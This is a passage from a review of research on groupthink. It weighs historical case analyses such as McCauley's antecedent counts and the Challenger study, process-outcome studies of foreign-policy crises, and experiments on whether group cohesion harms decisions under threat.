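The same account also supplies both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A historian who thinks a president bullied his advisers will probably describe both a domineering leader and silent members, so the two will correlate regardless of what actually happened. Aldag and Fuller's objection to the leadership experiments applies here too, because a group without methodical procedures will almost by definition search poorly for information. The model is therefore better evidence of how the elements of groupthink correlate in historical writing than of which elements cause others.

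### Counting antecedents

In 1989, McCauley reanalyzed the cases in Janis's second edition and split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group quickly agreed that the Soviet missiles called for a tough, military response, which McCauley considered groupthink. It then deliberated carefully before choosing a naval blockade. According to Esser's review, this gave McCauley six groupthink decisions and two others, and he checked each for eight antecedents of groupthink.

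| Decision | McCauley's verdict | Antecedents present, of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate | Groupthink | 8 |
| Vietnam | Groupthink | 6 |
| Missile crisis: respond militarily | Groupthink | 6 |
| Bay of Pigs | Groupthink | 5 |
| North Korea | Groupthink | 5 |
| Pearl Harbor | Groupthink | 3 |
| Missile crisis: choose the blockade | Vigilant | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | Vigilant | 4 |

Overall, the antecedents were present in 33 of 48 possible instances in the groupthink decisions (69 percent) and 9 of 16 in the others (56 percent). Cohesion was present in all eight decisions, so it does not distinguish the two groups. Without it, the figures are 27 of 42 (64 percent) and 7 of 14 (50 percent). The difference is small, and the number of antecedents does not reliably show whether a particular decision involved groupthink. The blockade decision had as many antecedents as the Bay of Pigs and more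 than Pearl Harbor.

McCauley concluded that it matters which antecedents are present, and that the best predictors were insulation, promotional leadership and members' similarity to one another. Only two of the eight decisions were vigilant, which is a weak basis for choosing among antecedents. If an antecedent unrelated to groupthink were missing from exactly two decisions, there would be a one in 28 chance that those were the two vigilant ones. McCauley considered several antecedents, which made such a coincidence more likely.

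Other evidence supports part of the list. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, impartial leadership again mattered, as did methodical procedures, but members' similarity was unrelated to faulty decision-making. Neck and Moorhead's 1992 study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking is consistent with these findings. By their account, the jury was insulated and its members were alike, yet it showed no symptoms of groupthink. Only two of the antecedents were missing, since the jury used methodical procedures and had no promotional leader.

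McCauley also asked why members had agreed with their groups. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, he found signs of compliance, meaning that people agreed in public without being convinced. In the other four groupthink decisions, members seemed to have accepted the group's view. The distinction depends on inferring from memoirs what members privately thought. According to Rajakumar, McCauley counted members as having complied if they doubted that a decision was right, but not necessarily if they doubted that the plan would succeed. If McCauley is right, two of Janis's main examples partly involved the fear of speaking out that Janis expected cohesive groups to overcome.

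### The Challenger statements

Esser and Lindoerfer applied numerical coding to a single disaster, the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. They searched the presidential commission's report on the accident for statements showing that an element of groupthink had been present or absent. They found 88, and about twice as many indicated presence as absence. In the 24 hours before launch, the share indicating groupthink rose and then stayed high.

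Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that, without a comparison case, the decision defects they found might fit any theory of poor decision-making. Accident commissions look for what went wrong, so their reports will cover ignored warnings more than heeded ones. An earlier successful launch would be the natural comparison, but nobody writes a similar report about successful launches.

Aldag and Fuller add that the rise before launch may just reflect the convergence any group needs to reach a decision. They also note that the study found no statements about cohesion, although Esser and Lindoerfer assumed that the group was highly cohesive. The study therefore describes the Challenger decision in Janis's terms but cannot show that groupthink explains it better than, say, schedule pressure does.

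### Whether a poor process leads to a poor outcome

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the final step in the theory, that defective decision-making leads to worse outcomes. They scored how presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for the seven decision defects. Outside experts rated each crisis's effects on American interests and on international conflict. Crises handled with more defects tended to end worse on both measures.

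This design improves on the Challenger study because the crises varied in how well they turned out and separate people judged the outcome. But it did not test whether groupthink caused the defects.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, also questioned the study's historical sources. He examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and argued that new evidence showed the sources used for it were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth published a reply the same year. An error in one case would not remove a pattern across 19, but if the sources for the best-documented case are unreliable, those for the others may be worse.

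A hard crisis could also cause both a rushed discussion and a bad result. Schafer and Crichlow (2002) provide some evidence against this in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*. They coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, all later than Janis's cases, and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. Stress, time pressure and other features of the situation had very little effect on how well groups handled information or on the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to outcomes. This is better evidence than the 1987 study for a link between process and outcome because the cases are new and there are more of them, but the coders still worked from case studies written after the event.

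*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) did more to separate the effects of the group from those of its circumstances. It covered every American case in a standard database of international crises and controlled for factors such as the difference in power between the opponents. Leaders' traits and the structure of their advisory groups still helped explain the severity of the violence the United States used. However, severity does not measure the quality of a decision, since a well-run group may choose to use a great deal of force.

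In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) applied the Q-sort to the top teams of seven large American companies. They studied each company at a time of success and a time of failure, so that it served as its own comparison. Failing teams resembled the groupthink ideal and successful teams the vigilant ideal, but the fit was far from perfect, and the successful teams also showed some signs of groupthink.

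## Why group cohesion rarely predicted poor decisions

Janis considered cohesion the most important antecedent of groupthink, but researchers who compared cohesive groups with others seldom found that the cohesive ones made worse decisions. Flaws in the studies partly explain this. Park (1990), in *A Review of Research on Groupthink*, objected that they covered few of the theory's variables and used unsuitable measures. According to Esser, Park found that most of the studies reported only partial support for their hypotheses.

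Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, statistically combined the results of nine laboratory studies and found that cohesion had no significant overall effect on the quality of decisions. But cohesive groups made worse decisions when their leaders were directive, when the groups were larger, and when cohesion meant that members liked each other. Cohesion did less harm when it meant commitment to the task or pride in the group. These comparisons divide a small set of studies in several ways, and the studies with larger groups may also have differed in other respects. Flowers and Leana found that directive leaders limited discussion in more and less cohesive groups alike. This need not conflict with the leadership result, since neither study measured the quality of the decision.

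Esser's review found weak or no support for the effects of cohesion, fairly consistent support for the effects of leadership, and some support for the effects of poor procedures. The evidence on procedures includes a 1993 experiment by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that had to decide unanimously made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Esser still thought it was too early to judge the theory, because researchers had not agreed on how to create cohesion and had no reliable measures of many symptoms. The lack of a cohesion effect may have several explanations, some more damaging to Janis's theory than others.

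### Groups that hardly differed in cohesion

A study cannot show what cohesion does if every group in it is cohesive. All the groups in McCauley's eight historical decisions were cohesive, and the same problem may explain why Tetlock and his co-authors found only a weak link between cohesion and poor decisions in their ten cases. Presidents tend to choose close advisers they trust, so researchers have few groups of strangers to compare them with.

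Experimenters can create groups that differ in cohesion, but the differences may be small. Turner and colleagues gave some three-person student groups name tags with a group name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, and had members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. Other groups got no name and listed their differences. When the researchers tested this procedure by itself on 72 students, the named groups scored higher on two established cohesion questionnaires. On one, which asks among other things whether members would socialize outside class, the averages were 17.59 and 15.16 out of 21, or 5.9 and 5.1 per question on a seven-point scale, so even the "low-cohesion" groups got on well.

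Weak cohesion cannot explain every failure to find the predicted effect. Flowers and Leana used groups of people who already knew each other and still did not find that these groups withheld more information than groups of strangers did.

Cohesion could also be a result of groupthink rather than a cause, as Steiner suggested in 1982. That would explain why Callaway and Esser found signs of groupthink only after regrouping the teams by the closeness members reported. In Turner and colleagues' first experiment, students under threat reported more cohesion afterwards, whether or not the experimenters had tried to make their groups cohesive. Reported cohesion therefore depends partly on what the group has just been through.

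### Different things called cohesion

Experimenters have tried to create cohesion through friendship, supposed compatibility and the prospect of a prize. According to Turner and colleagues, Janis defined cohesion as the desire for the rewards of staying in a pleasant or prestigious group. By that definition, someone may feel strong cohesion in a prestigious group while disliking everyone else in it.

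In a 1974 study of the Nixon White House, the psychologist Bertram Raven examined the relations among twelve people and found little mutual liking or esprit de corps. Loyalty to Nixon and a strong desire to belong held them together. In words that Turner and colleagues quote, they "wanted with all their hearts and souls to be in that group." Raven attributed this desire partly to low political self-esteem, since none of Nixon's subordinates had ever won an election.

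According to Esser, Janis replied in 1982 that only five people had made the main decisions about the Watergate cover-up: Nixon, Haldeman, Ehrlichman, Dean and Colson. Janis argued that this smaller group was cohesive because Dean was on good terms with Haldeman and Ehrlichman at the time. He may have been right about who made the decisions, but if investigators can redraw a group's boundary afterwards, they can often find a core of people who get along, and the claim that groupthink requires cohesion becomes very hard to refute.

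In 1990, Paul 't Hart reached a conclusion similar to Raven's when he examined the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. According to Esser, 't Hart argued that groupthink could occur without esprit de corps, because officials with strong ties to Reagan complied with what they thought he wanted.

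If Raven and 't Hart are right, experimenters who made students like each other created the wrong kind of cohesion. Yet in Mullen and colleagues' analysis, liking was the kind most closely linked to poor decisions. Liking may matter more among students who meet as equals, while dependence on a leader may matter more in a government. Settling this would require a study that varied both.

The kind of cohesion also matters in research on teams in general. Grossman, Nolan and colleagues (2022) pooled 195 results in *The team cohesion-performance relationship* and found that task cohesion was more strongly related to performance than social cohesion was. Group pride predicted performance better than they had expected. They studied team performance of all kinds and did not test groupthink, but their results suggest how studies of "cohesion" could average a helpful kind with a harmful one and find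 no overall effect.

### Cohesion under threat

Opposite effects can also cancel each other out within one experiment. Turner and colleagues put 180 students into 60 groups of three and varied both cohesion and threat. They created cohesion with group names and lists of similarities, and threat with a camera and the prospect of appearing in training tapes as a bad example. Each group advised a factory where an aging worker named Joe let work pile up. Raters scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, which the case ruled out, scored 1. Removing Joe from his station, the answer groups tend to settle on, scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

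| Mean quality of solution | Low threat | High threat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 | 3.10 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 | 2.90 |

The averages in the last column differ by only 0.2 points, but cohesive groups scored about 1.5 points lower than the others under high threat and about 1.1 points higher under low threat. An experimenter who varied only cohesion might therefore find that it hurt, helped or made no difference, depending on how threatened the students felt.

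The interaction between cohesion and threat was statistically significant, as was the harm from cohesion under high threat. The benefit of cohesion under low threat could be due to chance. Groups did not do very well in any condition, since even the best average was below the 4 points that a group earned for proposing to promote Joe.

An experiment with real friends also suggests that cohesion does harm only when combined with something else. Thompson, Kray and Lind (1998), in *Cohesion and respect*, compared groups of long-time friends with groups of strangers. People in authority treated some groups with respect and others with little. When the groups had to decide whether to persist with a losing course of action, friends who had received little respect were more likely than the other groups to increase their commitment. A lack of respect is not on Janis's list of antecedents, but it may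 threaten members' self-esteem, as the camera was meant to do.

It is less certain that Turner and colleagues produced groupthink, because groups with neither cohesion nor threat decided just as badly as groups with both. Members of the groups with neither may have bargained to win, as Janis had suggested, but the researchers did not check. Spending five minutes listing their differences may also have contributed, since it could have made them feel like opponents rather than just less cohesive.

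The manipulation checks also failed. After the discussion, members of the cohesive groups did not rate their groups as more cohesive, and members of the threatened groups did not report more threat overall. The cohesion questionnaire may have been faulty, because it also showed no difference among the 72 students whose answers to the two established questionnaires did differ. The threat ratings are harder to explain. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 2.47 and 2.38 in the two conditions with the worst decisions, and 1.99 and 2.01 in the other two. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, but they are consistent with a simpler explanation, that tense groups decided badly whatever had made them tense. Alternatively, discussions that went badly may have left their members tense.

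The symptoms also did not follow the predicted pattern. Members of cohesive groups were somewhat more confident in their solution and considered it less risky, and members of threatened groups listed more points in its favor, but these signs were not strongest in groups that were both cohesive and threatened. Neither condition affected how many alternatives members listed or how many facts they remembered from the case. Members could have rated the discussion favorably because they failed to notice or admit groupthink, but this explains the memory test results less well.

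### Protecting the group's image

Turner and colleagues interpreted groupthink as social identity maintenance, an effort to protect the group's image. People who see themselves as a group want to think well of it. When failure threatens that image, they may self-handicap by creating or claiming an obstacle they can blame for a poor result. If so, a group that already has an excuse should not need to handicap itself and should decide better.

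To test this, the researchers made 41 new groups cohesive and divided them among three conditions: no threat, the threat of the training tapes, and the same threat with background music. They told the groups with music that it would probably distract them and hurt their performance, and put up a sign about it in view of the camera. In an earlier trial with 40 groups, the music itself had made no difference to performance.

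Threatened groups without an excuse scored 2.17 on average. Those with the excuse averaged 3.68, close to the 3.66 of unthreatened groups. This time, the threatened groups also reported feeling more threatened. The result strengthens the evidence from the first experiment, where threat had lowered cohesive groups' scores from 3.40 to 2.39, a difference that was not statistically significant by itself.

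All 41 groups were cohesive, however, so the experiment cannot show that the excuse worked by protecting a shared image. The researchers took the idea from a study in which people who had struggled with unsolvable anagrams did worse on the next set, unless they could blame distracting music. Individuals may therefore react in the same way. In the first experiment, threat improved the decisions of groups with low cohesion, which is some evidence that the group matters.

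Other details do not look like Janis's groupthink. The threatened groups took about 26 minutes to reach a solution, or 29 with the music, while unthreatened groups took about 20, so the threatened groups were not rushing into agreement. None of the five symptoms the researchers measured differed between conditions.

A 1991 experiment by Kroon and colleagues, which Esser reviews, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that threats to a group's image harm its decisions. Participants played prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Those who would have to answer for their decisions, and so had their reputations at stake, found it harder to agree but made better and less risky decisions than those who would not. The benefits were greatest when members were individually accountable, perhaps because each had a personal reason to question the group.

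### Whether cohesion makes dissent safer

Another possible reason cohesion rarely harmed decisions is that it makes people freer to object, as Janis expected. Several experiments found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, but the difference was small in Turner and colleagues' experiment. Members rated their discomfort about raising disagreeable points at 1.64 out of 7 in cohesive groups and 1.99 in the others, so hardly anyone in either felt much need to keep quiet.

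Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, studied when people who identify strongly with a group speak against its norms. In two experiments, these strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm them as individuals. A further study found the same pattern in opinions people expressed in what they believed was an online chat room. Strong attachment can therefore encourage dissent, provided that members see a danger to the group. Loyal dissent may protect many close-knit groups but fail in the ones that worried Janis, whose members, in his theory, miss the danger because they rationalize warnings and feel invulnerable.

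Research on information sharing gives another reason to expect benefits from cohesion. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information were more cohesive and performed better. Sharing may create cohesion instead of resulting from it, but if close-knit groups generally withheld information, one would expect more cohesive teams to share less.

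### Confident teams in business crises

Choi and Kim surveyed corporate teams that had faced crises involving threat, surprise and time pressure. According to Janis, a strong sense of unity should do harm under these conditions. Yet teams tended to perform better when they believed that their solution was right and unanimous and that they were capable of good solutions. Choi and Kim named this cluster of symptoms "group identity," though they did not measure cohesion itself.

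Each person had rated both the team's process and its performance, so a generally positive attitude could have produced the link between the two. Choi and Kim therefore split each team in two and compared one half's account of the process with the other half's rating of the performance. The correlation between group identity and performance fell from .65 to .47, which suggests that such attitudes explained part of the link. The split does not remove any effect of hindsight, because both halves knew how the crisis had ended. A team that came through well may remember itself as more united and confident than it was.

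The questions also could not distinguish an illusion from a justified belief. One asked whether all members had completely agreed with the solution, but a team with a good solution may really agree on it. So the survey shows that confidence and agreement can accompany success, but not that illusions about them help.

Choi and Kim suggest that group identity might improve decisions up to a moderate level and harm them beyond it. If cohesion works the same way, a study that compares only low and high levels could miss the effect, because groups at both levels would decide poorly. Callaway and Esser regrouped their data in a way they had not planned, and the results fit this pattern on one of their two tasks.

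### Whether Janis was wrong

Flowers suggested that cohesion might have to be dropped from the theory. In 1998, Fuller and Aldag described "a quarter century virtually devoid of support" for groupthink as a whole. Esser, also in 1998, found too little evidence to decide. Whether the evidence supports Janis on cohesion depends on which of his claims is being tested.

Janis's "main principle," that the danger of groupthink grows with a group's amiability and esprit de corps, has found little support as a general rule. Mullen and colleagues found no overall harm from cohesion, and if Raven was right about Watergate, the group in Janis's best example of groupthink was not very amiable.

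The claim that groupthink requires cohesion is harder to test, because Janis would not count a bad decision by a loosely knit group as groupthink. The claim matters less if loosely knit groups fail in much the same way. Directive leaders also restricted discussion among strangers, and in Turner and colleagues' research, groups with neither cohesion nor threat made decisions as poor as those of groups with both.

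The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that cohesion makes a threatened group decide worse. In the first experiment, cohesion lowered the average score of threatened groups from 3.87 to 2.39. But that comparison involved only about half of the 60 groups, and the follow-up with the music could not repeat it because it had no groups with low cohesion.
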